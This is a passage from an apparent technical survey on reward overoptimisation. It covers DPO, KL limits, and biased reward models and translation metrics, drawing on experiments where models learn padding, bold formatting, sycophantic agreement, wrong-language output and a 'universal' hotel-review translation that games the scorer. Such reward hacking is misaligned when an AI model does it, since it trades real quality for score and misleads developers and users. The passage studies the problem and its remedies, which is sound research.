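| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
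| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table. Acceptability rises at first because the good answer outscores the mediocre one by 0.14, which is enough to matter even at a moderate β. By β = 0.03 the mediocre answer has almost disappeared, and the only way left to raise the score is to replace good answers with bad ones. Below a β of about 0.0083, the model is worse than it was before training.

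Two features of the example should worry a developer. First, the scorer looks good before training, with a correlation of 0.88 between its scores and true acceptability across the reference model's answers. Second, the problem is hard to detect from the score alone. When β is lowered from 0.03 to 0.01, the mean reward rises by only 0.004, a gain a developer might gladly accept, while acceptability drops by nearly eight points.

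The example is artificial, since a real model can give far more than three answers, but the same order of events should be common. Large differences in score, which are more likely to reflect real differences in quality, take effect first, and small differences take effect only under stronger optimisation.

### What binary labels add

The training described so far uses the scorer's numbers, but preference pairs record only which answer scored higher. In the example, the bad answer leads by 0.02. Under the Bradley–Terry model it should win only 50.5% of the time, but a deterministic scorer picks it every time.

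With deterministic labels, $p$ is 1 in the DPO formula and the factor is infinite, so the model that minimises the loss gives only the bad answer at any β. When training used the numerical rewards, a β of 0.1 kept acceptability at 0.824. Label accuracy would not reveal this problem either. If a developer draws two answers at random from the reference model and keeps the pair whenever they differ, the scorer labels 92% of the pairs correctly, and all its mistakes involve the bad answer.

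The bad answer is rare, so few pairs push the model towards it, and an ordinary training run would end long before the limit. How far the model goes therefore depends more on when training stops than on β.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, attribute a related argument to Azar and colleagues, who proposed a variant of DPO called IPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs widens, so it does not effectively enforce the limit on KL divergence. IPO instead penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target:

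$$
\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\beta[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]-1\big)^2\Big].
$$

If $y_1$ wins a share $p$ of the comparisons, this loss is lowest when the scaled gap is $2p-1$. At β = 0.1, an output that wins 60% of the time gains a factor of 7.4 instead of 58. One that wins every time gains a factor of about 22,000, which is still large but finite.

Human labels are also binary, but people disagree on close calls, so the preference probability $p$ stays near one half across many similar pairs whose responses differ little in quality. A deterministic scorer with a consistent bias favors the same kind of response in every such pair. Some of the apparent noise in human labels shows which differences are small, and replacing people with a scorer removes that information.

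### The measured rise and fall of quality

Finding out when true quality starts to fall takes many human judgements, because the differences between stages of training are small. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They used its labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

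The gold score rose, levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the curves with simple formulas, in which $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the proxy:

$$
R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).
$$

The formula on the left is for best-of-*n*, which means drawing *n* outputs and keeping the one the scorer rates highest, and the formula on the right is for reinforcement learning. In both, $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ the damage that eventually overtakes it. Best-of-*n* peaks at $d = a/2b$ and has lost all its gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is about 7.4. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for *n* up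 to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger proxies trained on more data gave higher peaks and less decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one.

Independent, normally distributed noise would have slowed the gains but not caused the fall. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the proxies' errors either had some other distribution or came from another kind of Goodhart effect.

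The experiment measures how far a proxy drifts from the gold model, whose scores it treats as correct even when they are wrong. The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, so they may well have shared some errors, which the experiment would miss. A proxy could therefore drift further from human preferences than these curves suggest.

Training with DPO on a fixed dataset leads to a similar decline, as Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2024. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. When the limit on KL divergence was loose, most runs did best after a quarter of the training data and got worse over the remaining three quarters.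 The smallest model declined almost at once. Quality fell less with IPO than with the other two methods, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted them about equally well, so the fit is weak evidence for the formula's particular shape. A DPO model's accuracy on preference pairs had little or no relation to the quality of its summaries. This finding is more useful to developers, because it means that someone who tracks only how well the model reproduces the labels would not see when quality starts to decline.

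An automatic judge scored these summaries, and its biases could have shifted the peak. Those biases could hardly have caused the whole decline unless the judge penalized something that the training labels rewarded. In that case, the labels and the judge's scores would reflect different standards of quality, which is another form of the same problem.

### Later work on the shape of the curve

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

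$$
\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},
$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, moving further from the reference model gains nothing more. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and so raises the achievable gain by about 41%.

A test of the formula repeated the gold-model design with current models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from the labels. The formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the results. It also held when the labels contained random noise, both in the experiments and in a proof for the case where labels are most likely to be wrong when the two responses have similar scores.

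This fits the contrast between noise and bias, because the noise that Aouad and colleagues added never favours any feature other than true reward. If a biased scorer supplied the labels, the same formula would presumably describe how well training recovers that scorer's ranking, including its bias, so more data would bring the model closer to the wrong target.

Quality does not always fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a scorer that adds the same constant to every true score. Its scores are all wrong, but they rank the outputs correctly, so optimising them does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then rise, depending on the conditions.

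In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues estimated how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids in which an agent looks for a route to a goal. They paired each true reward with proxies at varying distances from it and increased the optimisation step by step. True reward ended below its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. In their geometric explanation, the possible behaviours form a many-sided solid, and an agent that maximises a proxy moves up to the surface and then along it. The agent improves as long as its movement increases both the proxy and the true reward, but at an edge it may turn onto a face where the proxy still increases and the true reward decreases.

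The 19.3% figure depends on how the worlds and proxies were sampled, so it isn't an estimate of the risk for a language model. It does show that an imperfect proxy can be safe to maximise. Whether a particular scorer is safe depends on which outputs it overrates, and its average accuracy doesn't show which those are.

### When a limit on KL divergence fails

A KL limit protects a model by restricting how far it can shift toward outputs that the reference model rarely produces. If the reference model produces a kind of output with probability $q$, always producing that kind requires a KL divergence of at least $\log(1/q)$. The bad answer in Gans's example had a probability of 2%, so always giving it requires a divergence of $\log 50$, or 3.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). A model that uses bold text in 5% of its answers could use it in all of them with a divergence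 of 3.0 nats. For comparison, picking the best of 1,000 outputs gives a divergence of 5.9 nats by the formula that Gao and colleagues used.

A KL budget large enough to allow useful improvement therefore also allows faults that already occur occasionally in the reference model's output. Faults limited to rare inputs use even less of the budget, because the KL divergence is an average over inputs. Suppose one German sentence in ten contains a negation, and the reference model drops the "not" from 2% of those. Learning to drop it every time would add 3.9 nats to the divergence on each of these sentences, but only 0.39 nats on average across all sentences. The limit is most effective against outputs that the reference model would almost never produce.

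In their reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked much like early stopping. The gold score stopped rising sooner, but at any given KL divergence it was no higher than without the penalty. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the model they started from. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large values are extremely rare, loosening the penalty instead leads to arbitrarily high usefulness.

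The effect of a scorer's errors on training depends heavily on the tail of their distribution. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. An error above a million then occurs in one output out of $10^{18}$. If a model devotes one answer in a thousand to such outputs, its average score rises by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence is only about 0.03. The other 999 answers are unchanged, so the model is about as useful as before. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, devoting one answer in a thousand to outputs with errors above 10 raises the average score by only about 0.01, with a slightly larger KL divergence of about 0.045. The difference arises because the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of an output's rarity, while errors grow much faster than that logarithm in a heavy tail and more slowly in a normal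 one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar dividing line when outputs are simply selected by score, with no KL penalty. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, they model the score as true quality, spread evenly between 0 and 1, plus an independent error, and keep only the highest-scoring outputs. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the kept outputs rises to a plateau if the errors are exponentially distributed, but if the errors follow a heavy-tailed power law, it rises and then falls back to the average of randomly chosen outputs. As a rough guide for such cases, they suggest that even a correlation of 0.99 between score and quality does not justify keeping less than the top 14%. Pairing the best of 200 candidates with the worst is much more selective, since only the top 0.5% become preferred outputs.

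Their most pessimistic result applies when errors depend on quality. If the worst outputs also have the heaviest-tailed errors, stronger selection can lower average quality without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. A milder version of this effect seems plausible for learned scorers, which are trained on few badly broken outputs and may score them erratically.

How much of this applies in practice is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of several reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, but cautioned that future sources of reward might differ. Many scorers also return numbers in a fixed range, which limits the size of their errors, but bounded errors can still do harm when they depend on quality. In the three-answer example, the scorer overrates only the worst answer, by no more than 0.24, and that is enough to make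 the model end up giving that answer every time. Binary labels further weaken the protection of a fixed range, because a lead of 0.02 counts as much as a lead of 0.5.

### Bold text, lists and emojis

The clearest evidence that training picks up a small bias in the labels comes from research on formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how strongly scorers favour it. They took answers with a feature such as bold text and removed it without changing the content. An unbiased scorer would choose the formatted version half the time.

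| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% |
| FsfairX (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% |

Scorers of similar quality can have opposite biases, as the emoji column shows. People also favor some of these features. In 50,000 comparisons from LMSYS Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers, 7.6% of the preferred answers and 4.5% of the others contained bold text. That difference could arise because better answers are also better formatted. The paired test rules out this explanation for the automatic scorers.

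Zhang and colleagues then tested how many biased labels it takes to create such a bias. They built a preference dataset from UltraFeedback, removed every example that contained the formatting being tested, and added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version of an answer was always labeled as preferred. A reward model trained without the added pairs chose lists 51.0% of the time. That rate rose to 71.5% when the added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88.0%.

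The formula for DPO helps explain these numbers, since a reward model fits the same kind of comparison. The added pairs are less than 1% of the data, but they are the only evidence about lists, and they all favor the list. The two answers in each pair also have the same content, so only formatting can explain the label. So few pairs can bias the model because nothing else in the data contradicts them. A real dataset would contain some pairs in which the list loses, and these would weaken the effect.

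These reward models then labeled training data for chat models. For each of 59,000 prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote five answers, and the highest- and lowest-scored became a preference pair for DPO. The original model already used bold text and lists heavily, and all four versions trained with DPO used both more often, including the one whose reward model had received no biased pairs. That reward model was nearly neutral about lists when the content was the same, so the extra lists may have accompanied other things it rewarded, such as longer or more thorough answers. Deleting formatted examples from a scorer's training data does not stop the formatting from spreading.

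Training in several rounds, with new answers and new labels each time, made the bias worse. Zhang and colleagues started from a model that used less formatting and compared ordinary DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000, using the same biased reward model. After one round, the model trained in rounds was about as biased as the ordinary DPO model was at the end of training, and it later became more biased. Reinforcement learning with PPO, which scores new answers throughout training, also produced more bias than ordinary DPO. This is probably because a model that has begun to use more bold text produces more bold answers for the next round of labelling, which gives the scorer more chances to reward them.

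Other work suggests that repeated labelling has benefits. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites a comparison by Tang and colleagues in which methods that label new outputs during training also overoptimised, but achieved better quality for a given KL divergence than methods that use a fixed dataset. The two findings are compatible because fresh labels help a model find whatever the scorer rewards, including both better answers and more bold text. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, though each round helps less than the one before.

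### Length and flattery

Length is the most familiar bias in chat models. Zhang and colleagues found that in UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4, the preferred answers average 198 words and the others 175. In the human comparisons from LMSYS Arena, the averages are 192 and 160, so replacing people with a scorer did not introduce this bias. Citing earlier work by Park and colleagues, Rafailov and colleagues report that DPO makes answers longer and longer during training, while their true win rate stops improving at some point. At that stage, the model is learning mostly about length from the labels.

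The 2024 experiments also tested how well summary length alone predicts a trained model's implicit reward, the log ratio $h(y)$ in the DPO loss. Length predicted it better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, and better when the KL limit was tight. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL limit relies on the simplest feature that fits the labels. If so, tightening the limit reduces the total change in the model, but length may account for a larger share of that change. Raising β to tighten the limit may therefore reduce padding less than a developer expects.

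Flattery follows the same logic. Agreeing with the user is easy and already common in the reference model's answers, so the KL limit does little to prevent it, and a slight bias towards agreeable answers can spread quickly. The best-known case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, though that bias came from users' clicks, not an automatic judge. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes sycophantic agreement, padding and invented reasoning as strategies that reinforce one another in driving the score away from quality. Zhang and colleagues' paired test, in which GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with an affirmative tone 88.75% of the time, hints that automatic judges share the bias. However, the test did not cover endorsing false claims, which is different from sounding positive.

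Anyone who reads the outputs can see their length, formatting and tone, but Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, found that a judge's scores can also pass on small traces of traits unrelated to the task.

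## Errors that learned translation metrics miss, and what training makes of them

Translation is a good field for studying a scorer's blind spots because many translation errors are objective. A translation that changes the year 1970 to 1980 is wrong, however well it reads. Three experiments optimised translation metrics without using preference pairs, and each revealed errors that the metrics' good agreement with human ratings had hidden.

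### How COMET learns to score

COMET has two parts. An *encoder*, a language model pretrained on text in many languages, turns the source, the translation and the reference into vectors. A small network on top combines the vectors into one number. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) gives the training loss as the average squared difference between that number and a human rating:

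$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(f_\theta\big(\mathrm{enc}(s_i),\,\mathrm{enc}(h_i),\,\mathrm{enc}(r_i)\big) - y_i\Big)^2
$$

Here $s_i$ is the source, $h_i$ the translation, $r_i$ the reference, $y_i$ the rating and $f_\theta$ the small network. The QE version leaves out $r_i$.

The ratings come from WMT's yearly competitions. The most common kind is *direct assessment*, in which an annotator scores each translation from 0 to 100. Later campaigns moved to other methods, such as MQM, in which annotators mark each error and its severity. With either method, annotators rated the output of systems that someone thought good enough to enter. Those systems seldom return an empty line or answer in the wrong language, so the training data has few examples that show how bad such outputs are.

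Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, tested some of these errors by swapping worse outputs into one system's English–Russian translations from WMT 2023.

| Output for an English–Russian request | Average COMET score |
|---|---|
| The system's Russian translation | 0.853 |
| The same system's Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
| The same system's Chinese translation | 0.536 |
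| Unrelated Russian sentences | 0.463 |
| Empty lines | 0.316 |

The Ukrainian version loses less than 0.06, although a customer who ordered Russian would reject it. These scores were computed with a Russian reference. The QE version receives only the source and the translation, so it has no information about which language the developer wanted. For German–English, it scored an empty line above the system's real translation in 8 of 550 cases.

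A metric may also not learn to detect errors that occur only rarely in the rated data, because missing them adds little to its training loss. If 1% of the rated translations contain a wrong number and annotators deduct 20 points for it, ignoring numbers adds only about 4 to the metric's mean squared error (0.01 × 20²). Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET's scores differ from the human ratings by about 10 points on average, so its mean squared error is 100 or more. Learning to check numbers would therefore reduce the loss by 4% at most, and other improvements could achieve the same reduction more easily.

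COMET relies heavily on the reference when it has one. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) tested XCOMET-XXL, a large recent member of the family, on 6,902 examples. Replacing the source with an unrelated one lowered the average score from 0.882 to 0.840. Replacing the reference lowered it to 0.446, although the translation was still correct for its source. Much of the metric's ability evidently comes from comparing two texts in the target language. A developer who labels new text without references loses that comparison. The test does not show how well the metric scores translations from the source alone, which is how Agrawal and colleagues used xCOMET for MT-Pref.

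### Wrong numbers and names

The gentlest way to put pressure on a metric is to let it choose among finished translations. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, did this with COMET and trained no model on its choices. They built ordinary translation models for German–English and English–German, drew 100 translations of each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction, and kept the one COMET preferred. In place of a human reference, they used the samples themselves. Each candidate $h$ received its average score against all the samples in the pool $C$:

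$$
y^* = \arg\max_{h\in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{h'\in C} \mathrm{COMET}(x, h, h')
$$

The winner is the translation that COMET scores as most similar to the other samples. For a German sentence about a musician who left his band in 1970, the winner had 1980 instead. In another case, the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, was misspelled "Tebboene". Most of the samples in such cases had the right number or name.

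To see how often this happened, Amrhein and Sennrich used a program to flag mismatched numbers, then checked every flag by hand. For comparison, they ran the same selection with two simple metrics: BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference, and chrF++, a variant of chrF.

| Metric that chose the translation | Numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version (direct assessment) | 7.2% |
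| COMET, 2021 version (MQM) | 16.6% |

The newer version, trained to predict the more detailed MQM ratings, did worst. The pattern was similar for names. For English–German, a score that drops when names are missing or invented was 54% with the 2020 COMET, 62% with either simple metric, and 78% for a second human translation.

Amrhein and Sennrich tested COMET with both machine-made and human references, because its results with machine-made ones could reflect a lack of training on them. They introduced one error at a time into good translations and measured the drop in score. With the 100 samples as references, an error in a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, one in a name by 0.068, and one in an ordinary noun by 0.232. With two human references, the drops were larger, at 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360, but a wrong number still lowered the score only about a fifth as much as a wrong noun.

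They also found that two correct human translations of the same sentence differed in score by 0.111 on average, three times the 0.037 penalty for a wrong number. In a WMT test that compared a correct translation with a copy containing swapped numbers, COMET mostly preferred the correct one, because nothing else differed. Real candidates differ in wording too, and better-scoring phrasing can easily outweigh the penalty for a wrong number. The output with the wrong year can then become the chosen half of a preference pair.

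The obvious fix is to train the metric on more such errors. Amrhein and Sennrich added about 61,000 translations with damaged numbers and names to the original 640,000 rated ones, lowered their scores and retrained COMET. With the largest score reduction, translations chosen using the retrained metric had fewer wrong numbers and names in both translation directions. The metric still did worse than the better of the two simple metrics in all four comparisons, and more synthetic data did not help. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the encoder learns very similar vectors for different numbers during pretraining, and that this is hard to undo with later training.

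After retraining, the metric's correlation with human ratings of whole systems, the usual test, stayed within 0.006 of the original. Two scorers can therefore look equally good on a leaderboard while one picks translations with noticeably more wrong numbers.

The error rates probably overstate the danger for a strong system, because the translation models were small and their translations were sampled at random. Random samples contain more mistakes than the output of *beam search*, the usual method, which looks for the most probable translation. But developers who build preference pairs from a model's own samples also draw at random, so they get the same kind of candidate.

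### One hotel review for hundreds of inputs

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, put far more pressure on metrics by training translation models on them directly. Their method, *minimum risk training*, has the model propose 12 translations of a sentence and then shifts probability towards those that the metric scores well. Formally, it minimises

$$
\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)}\;\sum_{\hat y} P_\theta(\hat y\mid x)\,\Delta(\hat y, y),
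$$

where $y$ is the human reference and $\Delta$ is larger the worse the metric rates $\hat y$ against it. Unlike DPO on a fixed dataset, this scores new outputs throughout training.

Each training run used one metric, and every other metric was recorded at the point where the training metric peaked. These are the changes for English–German.

| Metric used for training | Change in its own score | Change in BLEU |
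|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | +15% | −100% |
| BARTScore | +92% | −100% |
| COMET | +13% | −15% |
| UniTE (reference only) | +19% | −32% |

For more than a third of the 3,003 test sentences, the model trained on BLEURT produced almost the same German hotel review instead of a translation. The output was identical for 689 sentences and differed by one capital letter for another 386. The garbled review praises the location and the helpful staff and contains a word that does not exist. BLEURT gave it 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was the single letter "a". Yan and colleagues call such an output a *universal translation* because it scores well against any reference.

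The damage depended on the language. Training on BLEURT reduced BLEU by 97% for English–Chinese and 51% for English–Finnish, but by only 1% to 7% for the three directions into English. Training on BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it, reduced BLEU by 98% or more in five of the six directions. A German–English model trained on BARTScore filled its output with repetitions of "Mallorca!"

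Yan and colleagues propose a different cause for each metric's fault. The English–German training corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, so a translation model can easily produce one. BLEURT was trained on human ratings and artificial examples that drew on the same kinds of text, which may have led it to score such sentences too highly. BARTScore's fault may lie in its design, because a score based on probability is higher for text that is easy to generate, such as endless repetition. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody retrained BLEURT without the hotel reviews to see whether the universal translation went away.

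The remedy was to hold the model to the words of the reference. Ordinary translation training does this by rewarding each correct word in turn, and Yan and colleagues mixed the two losses:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{metric}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{word}}
$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the metrics based on word matching held steady and the learned ones rose. Averaging BLEURT with either COMET or BERTScore, which compares texts word by word, also worked. The entropy of the test outputs measures their variety, and it is 11.55 bits when all 3,003 are different. Training on BLEURT alone lowered it to 6.58 bits, about the same as choosing evenly among 96 sentences. With either average, it was back at 11.55 bits.

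Training with COMET and UniTE did not collapse in any translation direction, but this is weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems. BLEU fell by 15% to 39% when they guided English–German training. Either freer rewording or worse translation could explain the drop, and no human evaluation determined which it was. COMET also peaked after 550 training steps, compared with 5,750 for BLEURT, so the model had less time to drift. Every sentence in this experiment also came with a human reference, which the scorer behind most preference labels does not have.

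### How a rare error takes over

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, scored translations without references. In each round, their model translated 1,024 sentences eight times each, a QE metric picked the best of each eight, and the model trained on those picks before the next round. This isn't preference training, because it uses no rejected outputs, but a developer who paired the best of each eight with the worst would have the same chosen translations.

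In one of their examples of what the scorer, COMET-QE-DA, could reward, the Chinese source was a short heading about how to drink Red Label whisky.

| Translation into English | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct | 2.84 |
| Correct, followed by five invented rules for drinking | 5.60 |
| Correct in meaning, but in German | 4.58 |

Mistakes like these were rare at first. They stayed rare through the early and middle rounds in some runs and then surged.

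A simple calculation shows why the surge comes late. Suppose one sample in a thousand is in the wrong language and the scorer always ranks it first. With batches of eight samples, a wrong-language sample would win 1 − 0.999⁸ of the batches, or 0.8%. If the model learned to reproduce the winners exactly, 0.8% of its next samples would be in the wrong language, and the share would rise to 6%, 40% and 98% over the following three rounds. Someone who read 100 outputs after the first round would have a 45% chance of seeing none in the wrong language. Real training moves more slowly, and no scorer prefers the error every time, but the error still starts out rare and then spreads quickly.

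He et al. tested 12 combinations of three QE metrics, two models and two groups of languages. The high-resource group paired English with Chinese and German, and the low-resource group covered directions among English, Ukrainian and Czech. Each cell gives the change in BLEURT on the test set, first for plain training and then with the penalty described below.

| Model and languages | COMET-QE-DA | COMET-QE-MQM | UniTE-MUP |
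|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, high-resource | +2.1 / +2.7 | +2.9 / +3.3 | +1.8 / +2.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, low-resource | +11.0 / +10.9 | +2.9 / +6.2 | +10.0 / +10.4 |
| NLLB-1.3B, high-resource | +0.5 / +1.9 | +7.7 / +8.2 | −0.2 / −0.7 |
| NLLB-1.3B, low-resource | −18.0 / +6.6 | −7.5 / +6.2 | −19.2 / +6.4 |

Plain training improved eight of the 12 combinations, including all six with Llama. The gains of 10 and 11 points are large. These figures slightly overstate how well plain training works, because they come from the checkpoint that did best on development data, and some runs got worse afterwards. In three of the four runs with COMET-QE-DA, BLEURT fell at some point while the reward kept rising. The exception was probably Llama on the low-resource languages, where the penalty made no real difference.

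It is unclear why NLLB collapsed on those languages and Llama did not, but He and colleagues suspect a combination of the language pair, the scorer and the starting model. A weak starting point cannot be the whole reason, since Llama began slightly lower on average.

The collapse with COMET-QE-DA was easy to miss because the average score from COMET, which unlike COMET-QE-DA uses a reference translation, rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18.0. Inspection showed that many outputs were in the wrong language, an error that both COMET metrics may penalize too little. Checking each translation direction separately would have given some warning, since COMET rose by 16.5 points for Czech–Ukrainian, where BLEURT fell by 13.3, but dropped for two of the other three directions.

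A program checks each candidate's language and the ratio of its length to the source's. The penalty gives a candidate that fails either check a score of minus infinity, so it loses to any candidate that passes. The length check is strict, accepting only the most common half of the length ratios in the parallel training data. In the worst COMET-QE-DA case, the penalty turned the loss of 18.0 BLEURT points into a gain of 6.6. The reward rose more slowly than without the penalty, as expected when part of the earlier rise came from errors.

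Professional translators compared Llama's translations between English and Chinese from before and after penalised training. They rated the new translation better or equal in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. Because those figures include ties, they are stronger evidence that training did no harm than that it helped much. The rules also cover only errors that a simple program can detect. With UniTE-MUP on the high-resource languages, NLLB got slightly worse with or without the rules. He and colleagues attribute this to other kinds of errors. They mention hallucinations (content with no basis in the source) as one kind that their checks cannot reliably catch.

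### The same holes in newer metrics

Better metrics still have these gaps. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) examined xCOMET and MetricX-24, the latter among the strongest metrics at WMT 2024. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, with 0 the best. For an English sentence that should have been translated into Chinese, a Korean translation scored −2.36 and an English rewording scored −3.08. A Chinese translation with an invented extra clause scored −2.05, the best of the examples. When they trained models on such scores with reinforcement learning, the model ended up repeating the source sentence in some language directions, and such a copy can get a perfect score from a QE metric.

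Their remedy extends the one from 2024. A translation in the wrong language gets the minimum of −25. Any other translation gets its MetricX score plus 20 times a measure of word matching:

$$
r_{\mathrm{wa}} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}
$$

$P$ is the share of the translation's words that match a word in the source, and $R$ is the share of the source's words that match a word in the translation. Padding lowers $P$ and omissions lower $R$. This correction can add up to 20 points to a metric with a range of 25, so it has nearly as much weight as the metric itself.

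Copying words from the source raises the matching score, which led to translations that mixed two languages. The language detector often missed these, so Liu and colleagues added a second detector for mixed text. With the full method, their models beat LLaMAX, a strong open multilingual model, by a wide margin across 1,414 language directions. They gave any output in the wrong language the lowest possible score in the evaluation as well, so that this error would not inflate the results.

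Word matching would barely penalize the missing "not" in the Ulm train example. If each German word matches its English counterpart and "does" matches nothing, "The train does not stop in Ulm today" has a matching score of 0.933, and "The train stops in Ulm today", which leaves *nicht* unmatched, has 0.923. After multiplying by 20, the difference is 0.2 points, while MQM deducts a full point for a single minor error. Checks on length, language and coverage stop a model from producing output that isn't a translation, but they are too coarse to prevent the loss of a small word that reverses the meaning.

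### Length bias in quality estimation

QE metrics can score a longer translation lower than a shorter one even when both are sound. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined consecutive segments of professionally checked translation into passages of one to five segments and scored each length. Since every segment was correct, the score should have stayed level. In all ten language pairs, all six metrics gave five-segment passages lower scores than single segments. MetricX-24 scores fell by 4 to 8 points on a 100-point scale, as much as one or two minor errors would lower them.

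They traced the penalty in MetricX-24 to its training data, where long passages without errors are scarce, so the metric learned to treat length itself as a sign of error. Larger versions of MetricX were no less biased in a related test. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length instead of total errors reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments, with little loss of agreement with human ratings.

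This bias does limited harm to preference pairs, because both outputs translate the same source and their scores fall by roughly the same amount. It matters more to a developer who keeps only outputs above a fixed score, since that rule would discard long passages regardless of quality. A bias that Zouhar and colleagues deliberately produced also matters more for a fixed cutoff than for preference pairs. When they removed the lowest quarter of the English–German ratings from COMET's training data, its average score for the same English–German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790.

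Preference labels depend on how a metric scores translations of the same source that differ in length. Zhang, Xu and colleagues had a language model rephrase translations, and kept 1,759 pairs that two professional annotators independently judged equal in quality. On these pairs, a metric with no length bias would prefer the shorter version half the time.

| Metric | Prefers the shorter, from English | Prefers the shorter, into English |
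|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With about 900 pairs in each direction, chance alone moves these figures by a point or two, so the evidence that xCOMET is biased is weak. MetricX out of English, CometKiwi into English and Gemini in both directions are clearly biased. Results vary widely between language pairs; CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 76% of the Japanese–English pairs but only 50% of the Arabic–English ones.

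A bias of this size is easy to overlook, but DPO can magnify it considerably. Its direction depends on the scorer. For translations into English, training on CometKiwi's labels should make the output terser, while switching to Gemini-2.5-Flash should make it wordier.

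## Embedding similarity as the labeller: generated sound and images

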